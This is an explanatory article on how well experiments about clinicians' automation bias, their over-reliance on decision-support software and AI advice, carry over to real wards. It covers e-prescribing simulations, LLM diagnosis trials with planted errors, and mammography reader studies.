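# Ecological validity of automation bias experiments in clinical decision support

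## Automation bias and what makes an experiment realistic

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of one's own checking, which leads users to repeat the automation's errors. In medicine, the advice comes from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, suggestions, risk scores or diagnoses for a particular patient. All such software is sometimes wrong, and researchers study how clinicians respond to its errors mostly through experiments. They give doctors, nurses or students a simulated prescribing task, written cases or medical images, along with advice that is deliberately wrong in places, and count how often participants follow the wrong advice. The ecological validity of these experiments is the extent to which their results hold in a real ward or clinic.

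### The two errors, and complacency

A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested for both by having medical students use a simulated prescribing screen. In some cases, an alert warned against a safe medicine, and a student who withheld the medicine because of the alert made a commission error. The same cases included a medicine that was dangerous for that patient, sometimes because it interacted with another drug on the list, but no alert appeared. A student who prescribed it anyway made an omission error.

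Such mistakes also happen to real patients. The patient-safety magazine PSQH, in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, describes a nurse who took a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet and noticed that the cabinet's screen did not match the patient's medication record. The nurse believed the screen, and the patient received diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart, instead of the epilepsy drug Dilantin. The mistake was discovered the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and pulse had dropped.

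This nurse had looked at both sources, which does not fit well with the usual account of automation bias as a shortcut that replaces looking. Lyell and colleagues point to experiments in which people made commission errors after opening all the information they needed, an effect that some researchers call "looking but not seeing". For a similar reason, Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance", which Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) use to define the term in *Automation bias*. The word suggests a single cause, and with it a remedy such as training, when several mechanisms can produce the same error. An experimenter sees the error but has to infer that the participant relied on the software, and the design of the experiment has to support that inference.

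Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is the failure to monitor automation carefully because it seems reliable. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, it affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Researchers draw the line between the two terms differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link errors from wrong advice to automation bias and errors from missing advice to complacency. The 2010 review and Lyell and colleagues count both errors as automation bias, which is more convenient for clinical work because one piece of software can cause both. Under either definition, an experiment that gives participants a single task in a quiet room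 may lack the competing tasks that lead people to stop monitoring.

The idea of automation bias came from aviation, and the question of how far experimental results generalise is about as old as the field. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues were writing about the bias at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1996 (*Decision Making In A High-Tech World*), when cockpit computers had already begun to plan fuel-efficient routes and diagnose faults. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse than those who had only the instruments. The participants were 80 student volunteers using a basic simulator (*Safety in Avionics*, Aviation Today, 2000), so the experiment differed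 considerably from the work of an airline crew. Other studies did use professionals. In *Automation Bias*, for example, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits.

Medical researchers came to study automation bias through decision support. In 2017 Lyell and colleagues could cite only a few health-care studies, including studies of software that marks suspected cancers on mammograms and software that interprets electrocardiograms. Researchers have since turned to AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes how clinicians who use AI can make both errors, and cites a randomised study in which physicians working with a large language model showed automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning. Fluent and confident text may well make the bias more likely, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026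 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

### Four ways for a study to go wrong

Researchers use "validity" to mean several different things. A hypothetical study with invented numbers can illustrate the differences. A hospital wants to know how often its junior doctors obey false drug alerts. Researchers ask 60 of them to prescribe for 20 patients described in writing, using a copy of the hospital's own software. The alerts are switched on for ten of the patients, and a few of the alerts are false. The researchers count the safe drugs that the doctors withhold.

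Internal validity is the extent to which a difference found in a study comes from what the researchers varied. It fails if every doctor sees the ten patients without alerts in the morning and the ten with alerts at the end of a shift. Tiredness could then explain why the doctors withheld more drugs, and the researchers could not tell from the data whether tiredness or the alerts were responsible.

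Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the concept it stands for. Suppose the researchers fix the order of the cases, but some doctors respond to a false alert by looking the drug up, find an ambiguous entry in the reference book and withhold the drug to be safe. A count of withheld drugs would wrongly include these doctors as cases of automation bias, even though they checked the alert. This would be a problem with construct validity even if the alerts caused the behaviour and the same doctors might behave the same way on the ward.

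External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. For example, if a hospital's pharmacists have spent years teaching junior doctors to question alerts, the results of a study of those doctors may hold on their own wards but not at a hospital in the next town.

Ecological validity concerns whether a test result holds in the natural setting. Suppose doctors are tested in a quiet room with five minutes for each patient, but on the ward they have one minute and a ringing phone. Ten other hospitals could repeat the test and get the same result, and it could still be wrong for the wards of all eleven. Strictly, this is also a failure of external validity, which includes generalization across settings, and Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, note that many authors use the two terms interchangeably.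 The narrower term is still useful because a result can replicate across many experiments without ever being tested in practice.

Real experiments show the same separation. *Augmentation or erosion?* credits a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues with strong internal validity, in part because the study tested the same radiologists with both correct and incorrect suggestions. However, the suggestions were only presented as coming from a new AI product, and the review warns against applying the study's figures directly to practice.

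### Two meanings of ecological validity

"Ecological validity" originally had a more exact meaning and described perceptual cues rather than experiments. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked at Berkeley from the late 1930s, held that people never directly perceive most of what they care about and have to infer it from imperfect cues. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a person guessing a stranger's age from hair colour, skin and posture. A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the true age. Cue utilisation is the correlation between the cue and the guess, and achievement is the match between the guess and the true age.

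A drug alert is also a cue, so its ecological validity can be calculated. Take 1,000 invented prescriptions of which 50 are dangerous, and software that raises an alert on 45 of the dangerous ones and on 45 safe ones. Let *a* be the dangerous prescriptions with an alert, *b* the safe ones with an alert, *c* the dangerous ones without and *d* the safe ones without. The correlation between alert and danger is

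(*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)],

which comes to about 0.65 for these numbers. Now take an equally invented experiment with 40 prescriptions, 20 of them dangerous, and alerts on ten of the dangerous and ten of the safe ones. The correlation is zero. The alert carries no information, and a participant who noticed this would do well to ignore it.

Brunswik criticized this kind of distortion. In the rat mazes of his day, food was always behind the black door and never behind the white one, so door color predicted its location perfectly. Other experiments removed the link between variables altogether. Outside the laboratory, most cues are only partly reliable. Brunswik therefore proposed a separate requirement for experiments, called representative design. Researchers should sample situations from those in which people actually act, just as they sample participants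 from a population. An experiment should at least cover the range of each important variable, and preferably match its distribution too.

Hammond (1998) argues in *Representative Design* that a sample supports conclusions only about the population it was drawn from, and that psychologists applied this rule to people but forgot it for everything else. He calls this a double standard. His example is research on how well people judge the character of others, in which hundreds of participants would judge a single person and the researchers would then report on judgements of people in general. The imagined hospital study has the same weakness if it uses 60 doctors to justify a claim about doctors but only 20 cases, chosen for no stated reason, to represent all prescribing. In a 1956 remark quoted in *Representative Learning Design and Functionality of Research and Practice in Sport*, Brunswik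 suggested that sampling situations might be even more important than sampling people.

By Hammond's account, experimental psychologists had two replies. The first was that sampling situations is impossible, or at least difficult. Hammond expected this objection to fade as recordings of radar screens and medical displays made real conditions easy to replay. That seems right for clinical software, since hospitals hold records of past cases. The second reply was that experimenters want to test a hypothesis under suitable conditions and don't want to generalise beyond them. Hammond saw an impasse here. Banaji (1989) takes the experimenters' side, warning that an obsession with realistic methods can compromise genuine accomplishments, and parodies that obsession by imagining early chemists who insist on studying how dough rises and sauces curdle.

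For automation bias, much of this dispute disappears once it is clear what a study claims. Showing that a false alert can make a doctor withhold a safe drug requires good controls but hardly requires typical cases. A study that reports how often this happens makes a claim about a population of situations, so it should give some explanation of how it sampled them.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines ecological validity in its broader, modern sense, as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments or can be generalised to them. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits this sense to Martin Orne and accepts both it and the older one, because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment itself. The invented alert, for example, is a worthless cue, so doctors in the experiment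 have no reason to treat it as they treat a fairly good cue at work.

Critics usually complain that researchers use "ecological validity" in its modern sense without saying what they mean. Holleman and colleagues find that researchers seldom give a definition or any criteria, and that some use the term to attack experiments they dislike. Similar disputes go back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who shut cats in puzzle boxes to study how they learn. A critic named Mills called the surroundings unnatural, and Thorndike answered that Mills had not named one concrete thing wrong with them. Remigereau, Darses and colleagues (2024), in *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment*, found so little consensus on the term that they worked with external validity instead. The encyclopedia is less critical of the change in meaning, since ideas evolve, but it also warns against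 treating the term as a box to tick in one's own work or using it to attack other people's.

Ecological validity here means the extent to which behaviour in a test generalises to the natural setting. *Usability Evaluation Ecological Validity* (Marcilly, Monkman and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for health software. A claim of ecological validity needs to specify the setting, such as night-time prescribing on a medical ward or the reading of screening mammograms, because an experiment's results may generalise well to one and very poorly to the other.

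### Looking like the ward and making the same demands

Marcilly and colleagues use a list of seven features of a test that can be more or less lifelike: the users, the environment, the training, the clinical scenario, the involvement of patients, the software and the hardware. The list is a useful prompt, but it does not show which features matter for a given behaviour. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* adds that the task should call up mental processes similar to those of everyday life, which a lifelike appearance cannot ensure.

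Remigereau and colleagues tried to capture the key features of an infantry squad leader's job in laboratory tasks, without copying the job exactly. To study squad leaders' mental load, they held 27 interviews, filmed 32 hours of training exercises and worked out what the job demands: watching for changes, finding directions, passing on messages and positioning teams. They then matched each demand with a laboratory task. In one task, the participant has to spot symbols that appear, vanish or move on a map, which looks nothing like a battlefield.

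For automation bias, the likely demands include the effort that checking takes, the other work that competes for attention, and what the user has learned about the software's track record. A plain web page might reproduce all three, while a mock ward with a mannequin and a beeping monitor reproduces none of them if the participant has one patient and plenty of time. Researchers have to argue this case by case, because some physical details do change the demands. For example, checking is easier in the test if a drug reference opens in one click there but takes six at work.

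### Why the direction of the error matters

The little direct evidence available does not show that artificial tests err in a consistent direction. Marcilly and colleagues had 30 doctors and nurses use a monitor that estimates pain in patients who cannot report it, once in a lifelike simulation and once in a simple test where they only told an observer what they would do. The participants made 14 errors in the simulation and 17 in the simple test, with the same number of severe errors in each. These numbers are too small for statistical inference, and errors in using a device are a wider category than automation bias. The study cannot establish how much realism matters, but it does not support applying a standard correction to results from artificial tests.

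An experiment may also overstate the danger of automation bias because the researchers have planted far more wrong advice than the software gives in practice, because carelessness puts no patient at risk, or because no pharmacist checks the prescriptions. It may understate the danger because participants know they are being watched, have time to check the advice, and become suspicious after the second bad alert. Wickens and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct automation. Few participants in a half-hour session can experience that failure as a clinician would after months of correct advice.

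Several of these pressures can act in the same experiment, and nobody knows in advance whether their combined effect will make the estimate of automation bias too high or too low. Hospital managers who trust an estimate that is too high may turn down software that would have prevented more errors than it caused. If the estimate is too low, they may decide that a pharmacist's second check is no longer worth paying for.

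## Experiments with simulated prescribing and written cases

To count automation bias errors, researchers need cases with a known right answer, advice that is wrong in known places, and a record of what clinicians decide without the advice. Patient records seldom contain all three, so researchers usually write the cases and the advice themselves. The 2017 e-prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is worth following step by step because they explain most of their choices and several later experiments on diagnosis have a similar design.

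### Writing scenarios with one right answer

The researchers based the task on observations of electronic prescribing on a medical ward in a large teaching hospital. They chose a task that junior doctors often do, entering the medicines of newly admitted patients. Each of the nine scenarios gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. Four hospital doctors, a registrar in medical pharmacology and two pharmacists advised on the content, and a consultant physician who specialised in pharmacology reviewed the scenarios for clinical relevance.

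Every list included exactly one medicine that was unsafe for that patient in any circumstances. If the error had been debatable, a student who prescribed the drug might simply have disagreed with the researchers. A clinical pharmacist independently rated the possible harm and judged one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. The researchers also chose other medicines that nobody could reasonably object to. This makes the scoring unambiguous but limits the experiment to clear-cut decisions, whereas a doctor on a ward also has to prescribe drugs that are risky but still worth giving.

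The six simple scenarios each contained three medicines to prescribe and three other pieces of information, such as symptoms, test results or allergies. The other three scenarios each contained 17 pieces of information, including eight medicines. The researchers reasoned that longer scenarios take more work to check because each extra item could interact with a drug.

### Scripting the software

The students worked in a web-based prescribing system that the researchers had built, so the researchers could control when an alert appeared and what it contained. The alert opened after a student entered a prescription. The student could then remove the medicine, or keep it and give a reason. Students could open the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference, from the alert, the medication chart or the order screen.

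The experiment had three conditions. When the support was correct, only the dangerous medicine triggered an alert. When it was incorrect, a safe medicine triggered the alert instead. When there was no support, the researchers told students that the software was not checking anything and advised them to use the handbook.

The instructions matter as much as the alerts. Students believed that they were evaluating software under development, and the researchers told them to act as if the patient were real. The researchers also said that initial testing had shown the alerts to be "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, so students should always check the handbook and follow it if the two disagreed. This rule helps protect construct validity against ambiguous reference entries.

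The instructions described the alerts as much better predictors of danger than they were in the scenarios. In the six scenarios with support, half of the alerts were false and half of the dangerous medicines had no alert. Across the 28 medicines in those scenarios, the alerts' ecological validity, meaning the correlation between alert and danger, works out to about 0.36.

### Assigning the conditions and scoring the decisions

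Each version of the support appeared at three levels of difficulty: a simple scenario, a simple scenario with an interruption, and a complex scenario. Every student completed one scenario in each of the nine resulting conditions. The researchers randomised which scenario each student received in each condition, the order of presentation, and whether the scenarios without support came first or last. As a result, an unusually hard scenario did not always fall in the same condition, and tiredness at the end of the session did not always worsen the results for the same version of the support.

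The 120 participants were in the last two years of a medical degree at Australian universities. Only seven had training in e-prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as fair. They received two cinema vouchers and a certificate.

The researchers did not count an omission error if a student prescribed the dangerous medicine but made it safe, for instance by lowering a harmful dose. They compared conditions using McNemar's test, which suits yes-or-no results from the same people and depends only on those whose results differed between conditions. They had calculated that 120 students would be enough to detect a difference of 25 percentage points.

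### What the students did

The percentages below are the share of students who made each error.

| Scenario | Error | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Omission | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | Omission | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex | Omission | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| All | Omission | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Simple | Commission | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
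| Simple, interrupted | Commission | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | Commission | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
| All | Commission | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions, while incorrect support made both omission and commission errors much more common. Students missed 77.8% of the dangerous medicines when the software failed to flag them, but they also missed about half with no software, so automation bias cannot account for the whole figure. Only the difference, 28.7 percentage points, can reasonably be attributed to the missing alert. The commission error rate needs a much smaller correction, because students rarely withheld a safe medicine when no alert told them to.

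Lyell and colleagues report that incorrect decision support increased prescribing errors by 86.6%. This is a relative increase in errors of all kinds, from 320 to 597, including slips such as copying a dose wrongly. The increases in omission errors given in the paper's abstract, such as 33.3% for simple scenarios, are differences in percentage points, so they cannot be compared directly with the 86.6% figure.

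Some students departed from the rules as a doctor might, so they evidently treated the task as more than a test of obedience to alerts. The researchers had asked them to leave out any unsafe medicine, but in 43 cases students seemed to have substituted another drug, and in 36 of these the original medicine was in fact dangerous. Students also overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios, giving reasons such as the patient's usual dose or the condition that needed treatment.

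Neither interruptions nor complexity had a detectable effect on automation bias. The researchers suggest that the half-finished order on the screen helped students resume their work, and that the simple and complex scenarios may have been too similar in difficulty, since students missed nearly half of the errors in both. The design of the interruption may also have affected the result, because it appeared only while a student was reading drug information. Students who never opened any were never interrupted, so the researchers excluded them from that comparison. This removed 36 students from the interrupted scenario without support, 22 from the one with correct support and only four from the one with incorrect support. The comparison therefore tests whether interruptions affect people who look up drug information.

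The same exclusions suggest that 116 of the 120 students opened some drug information in the interrupted scenario with incorrect support, and that 69 of those 116 still withheld the safe medicine after the false alert. Some may have looked up a different drug or closed the page quickly, so it is unknown how many read the right entry and still followed the alert.

### Measuring whether students checked

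In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera analysed how much medical students checked references, because an error count alone cannot distinguish students who did not look from those who looked and misread. Students spent a smaller percentage of their time viewing references when they had decision support than when they had none. When the support was wrong, those who checked less tended to make more prescribing errors.

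This fits the idea that people use software in place of their own checking, for which error counts alone give only indirect evidence. It is weaker evidence that more checking would have prevented the errors, because Lyell and colleagues did not assign students to check or to skip checking. A student who knew little about drugs, or who wanted to finish quickly, could have both checked less and made more errors. Still, researchers who build the software can record every page participants open with little extra effort, which helps show whether an error came from not looking.

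### Using the same method for diagnosis

*Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support* (Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, 2024) turned this approach into general guidance. It describes a chain of events in which a clinician uses the software, receives information from it, makes a decision and perhaps changes the patient's care, which may affect the patient's health. A researcher can intervene early in the chain, by providing or withholding the software or by making its output right or wrong, and then measure the clinician's decisions and planned care. A simulation cannot measure effects on patients' health, so the researcher has to judge decisions against a standard such as a clinical guideline.

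They recommend starting from a decision the participant has the authority to make. A radiologist reading an X-ray decides what to report, while a general physician decides on the diagnosis and treatment. The simulation also needs the information and tools normally used for that decision, such as the patient's symptoms and an image viewer that can zoom and adjust brightness. Clinical experts should help write the scenarios and should validate them and the answers.

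In their example, 34 students in the last two years of medical school worked through nine scenarios, three in each condition. Each scenario combined a short written patient case, or vignette, with a chest X-ray. Two of the X-rays were normal, and the others fitted conditions such as pneumonia, a collapsed lung or heart failure. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and presented it as the output of an AI, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". Correct advice named findings that belonged to the true diagnosis, and incorrect advice named plausible findings that were absent. A radiologist validated the scenarios and the diagnoses.

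Students diagnosed 60% of cases correctly without support, 81% with correct advice and 49% with incorrect advice. Each figure rests on about 100 diagnoses, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the 11-point loss from incorrect advice is a rough estimate. The paper presents the study as a feasibility demonstration, and the results do show that the method is feasible.

Students gave a provisional diagnosis after reading the vignette, then saw the X-ray and the advice together and gave a final diagnosis. If a student changed a correct first answer to a wrong one, either the X-ray or the advice could have caused the change. To attribute such changes to the advice, researchers would need to ask for another diagnosis after showing the X-ray and before showing the advice.

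When researchers write the advice, it is also unclear whether the experiment measures a response to automation or to advice of any kind. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases. A study that attributes all its advice to AI can show that wrong advice misleads clinicians, but it needs a comparison with advice attributed to a human to show that the AI label makes a difference.

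### Wrong advice from a language model

Large language models give a diagnosis and an argument for it, so an experimenter can plant errors in both. A team at Lahore University of Management Sciences did this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult conventional references and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

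Twenty-two of the physicians saw recommendations with no deliberate errors. The other 22 saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

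Under the plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed them, for the final diagnosis, and for up to three sensible next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%; the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. On the final diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%. The final-diagnosis score is closer to a count of commission errors, while the total score also falls when flawed advice damages the reasoning behind a correct diagnosis.

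The difference probably understates how much a flawed recommendation affects a physician who reads it. Only three of the six cases in the second group contained errors, and the averages appear to cover all six. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial therefore estimates the effect of making partly wrong advice available, which is useful to a hospital that lets its doctors decide whether to consult AI. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

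The trial also does not measure the value of training. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained physicians for comparison. These physicians were still susceptible to automation bias after twenty hours of instruction, but untrained physicians might have scored even lower.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, kept the six vignettes and the three deliberate errors but used ChatGPT-5.1 and gave the errors to both groups. Of the 72 trained physicians, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

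The planted errors may make such a warning look more effective than it would be in practice. The other models may easily detect an error that a researcher inserts into one model's text, because they had no part in making it. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar material could well make the same mistake and show a green light. A trial using naturally occurring errors could settle this.

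### Advice that the AI withholds

Experiments can also use errors from a real model. A team based largely at the University of Michigan has studied clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, a dangerous loss of lung function that often has more than one cause. Its first randomised vignette survey, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), exposed clinicians to deliberately biased AI. The team later cited it as evidence that overreliance on incorrect predictions can lead to incorrect diagnoses.

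*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the follow-up by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, tested whether hiding bad predictions solves the problem. They recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states, mostly attending physicians, with the rest mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The 45 cases came from real patients. At least four physicians had reviewed each record and rated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the patient's breathing failure. The clinicians estimated the same three likelihoods and then chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

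The team had trained the model on chest X-rays and clinical data. It scored each of the three causes for each of the 45 patients, giving 135 predictions. The researchers compared these with the physicians' diagnoses and identified 28 that were almost all wrong. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it, and three of the six included at least one of these bad predictions. One group of 125 clinicians saw every prediction. The other 134 clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them in place of the bad predictions.

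"Selective prediction" usually means that software withholds output it identifies as uncertain or probably wrong. The researchers instead used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so that they could isolate how clinicians react when a model gives no prediction. They also withheld a few correct predictions so that the selection would not be perfect. A working system would have to detect errors without knowing the diagnosis, and would presumably show clinicians more of them.

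The results below cover only the conditions for which the model's prediction was bad.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition that was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the extra missed treatment. Before continuing, clinicians in that group had to confirm that a deferral gave no information about whether the patient had the condition, yet they still left more conditions untreated than clinicians without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or that causes with a visible score came to mind more easily. Either way, the result resembles an omission error, although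 clinicians had been told that the software was giving no advice.

In the comparison with unaided clinicians, the three cases without AI always came first, so practice, boredom or fatigue could have contributed to the changes that followed. The comparison between the two AI groups avoids this problem because the clinicians who saw the bad predictions were chosen at random. Those groups scored 50% and 55% correct, but the authors report significance tests only against the cases without AI. The evidence for a rise in missed treatment is therefore weaker than a difference between randomised groups would have been.

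Running such studies online can make it hard to confirm who is answering. The team excluded answers from thirteen people who completed the survey unusually quickly at an odd hour and did not reply when asked to confirm their medical training.

### What a written case controls and what it removes

In scenarios and vignettes, every participant meets the same error at the same point, with the same evidence available to detect it. Researchers can change the advice without changing the patient's case, which rarely happens in a hospital. They can also include an error that would be lethal in practice, because no patient receives the medicine. Lyell and colleagues argue that research on automation bias depends on such methods, since testing wrong advice on real patients would be neither feasible nor ethical.

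Written cases are less realistic than ward practice, starting with how the clinician receives the information. In the respiratory survey, a physician on the team shortened each patient's admission notes, and 15 specialists in internal medicine tried out drafts until they consistently agreed that a case held enough information for a diagnosis. This is sensible preparation for a fair test, but it means that somebody else had already examined the patient, chosen which findings to record and made sure that nothing essential was missing. A clinician on a ward does that work personally, and wrong advice can influence which questions the clinician asks.

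Some vignettes remove more of the clinical task than others. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment in breast imaging, residents read descriptions of mammogram and ultrasound findings rather than viewing the images. Experts had reviewed the scenarios, and the paper recommends language models as an inexpensive way to produce more. Because the descriptions already stated the findings, the experiment cannot show whether advice changes what a radiologist sees in an image. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) restores a different part of the task, because its AI made spoken suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient.

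Participants also cannot question a patient who exists only on paper. Some students in the e-prescribing experiment kept a dangerous medicine because the patient already took it regularly, and they had only the handbook for a second opinion. On a ward, they could have asked the patient how long the treatment had lasted and whether it had caused any trouble. They could also have asked a senior doctor about an alert that looked odd, and a pharmacist might have questioned the prescription later.

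Vignettes also usually require an immediate decision. Physicians in the Lahore trial earned points for naming the next tests they would order, but they received no results that could have contradicted the software. In the respiratory survey, clinicians chose treatments using information about the patient at a single point in time. In practice, a hospital doctor who is unsure whether heart failure is causing a patient's breathlessness can give a diuretic, see whether breathing improves after a few hours, and then reconsider the AI's prediction.

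## Experiments with medical images

Experiments with images can test whether wrong advice changes what a clinician sees, which the written breast-imaging cases could not. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of medical images for which the researchers know the correct answers. In these experiments, the clinicians also see AI output, which is wrong for some images.

### Running a reader study

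Researchers begin by choosing images with a known answer. Mammograms suit this well, because a tissue sample or later follow-up usually settles whether a woman had cancer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used pathology or three years of follow-up. Other tasks have no such outside check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked pathology experts what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The correct answers came from public collections of images with labelled cells, and at least one expert pathologist had reportedly verified the labels. A participant who disagrees with an answer of this kind may occasionally be right.

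As with written cases, researchers can invent the AI output or use a real model, whose mistakes are more realistic but harder to control. Rosbach and colleagues used the actual predictions of a model they had trained, partly to prevent their own expectations from influencing the output. They trained it on only one of the study's three image collections. It was highly accurate on about half of the study images and made substantial errors on the rest. Taib and colleagues used a commercial product and controlled its errors by selecting images on which it had failed.

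Researchers also have to decide when readers see the output. They can ask for a first judgement, then show the output and allow a revision, which records every change of mind. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* did this with radiology residents, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, and gave a reason for each revision. When they changed a category, the reasons fell fairly evenly into three groups: the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their first judgement, or they had another or unclear reason. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

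An experiment in which readers search the image before the AI output appears cannot detect whether AI leads people to search less carefully. Software that displays its marks as soon as an image opens needs to be tested with the marks visible from the start. In AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the researcher Gommers describes reader studies under way to compare immediate display with display on request.

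Researchers can compare reading with AI from the start to unaided reading by having each person read the same images twice. They leave a washout period between the two readings so that readers forget the images and their answers. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks, and Taib and colleagues left six. No single length suits every study, because people remember unusual images longer than ordinary ones. A simple way to check whether the gap was long enough is to ask readers at the second session which images they recognise.

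A washout period between readings makes single changes of answer harder to interpret, because experts sometimes judge the same image differently on different days. Suppose a hypothetical pathologist estimates that 28% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then estimates 23% two weeks later, without AI either time. If the laboratory's cut-off is 25%, the answer has changed from sufficient to insufficient. If an AI had given a figure below 25% at the second reading, the change would have looked like automation bias. Researchers could measure how often such changes happen without AI by having a control group read the images twice unaided.

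Both teams had everyone read without AI first, so practice could have affected the comparison, as in the respiratory survey. Having half of the readers start with AI would balance such effects, but those readers would then also have to forget during the washout what the AI had marked. Within each round, Rosbach and colleagues varied the order of the images using a Latin square, in which every image appears equally often in every position.

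Researchers score the answers differently depending on the task. When readers decide whether cancer is present, researchers usually report sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers find, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers clear. When readers choose a category, researchers can count exact matches with the correct answer. When readers estimate a percentage, researchers can measure its distance from the correct answer or check whether it falls on the right side of a clinical threshold.

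### Invented suggestions for mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a fictitious AI system. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that they believed came from the AI. The interface, pictured in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), appears to evaluate each image and then displays a heat map that the reader can switch off.

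The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a much higher error rate than systems in clinical use have. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The figures for their experience reading mammograms come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

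| Group | Readers | Mean mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the average inexperienced reader categorized between two and three correctly, and the average very experienced reader between five and six. Experience therefore helped but did not protect anyone fully. The radiologists labelled "moderately experienced" had spent little more than a year on mammography, so the experiment provides little evidence about radiologists with, for example, five years in breast screening.

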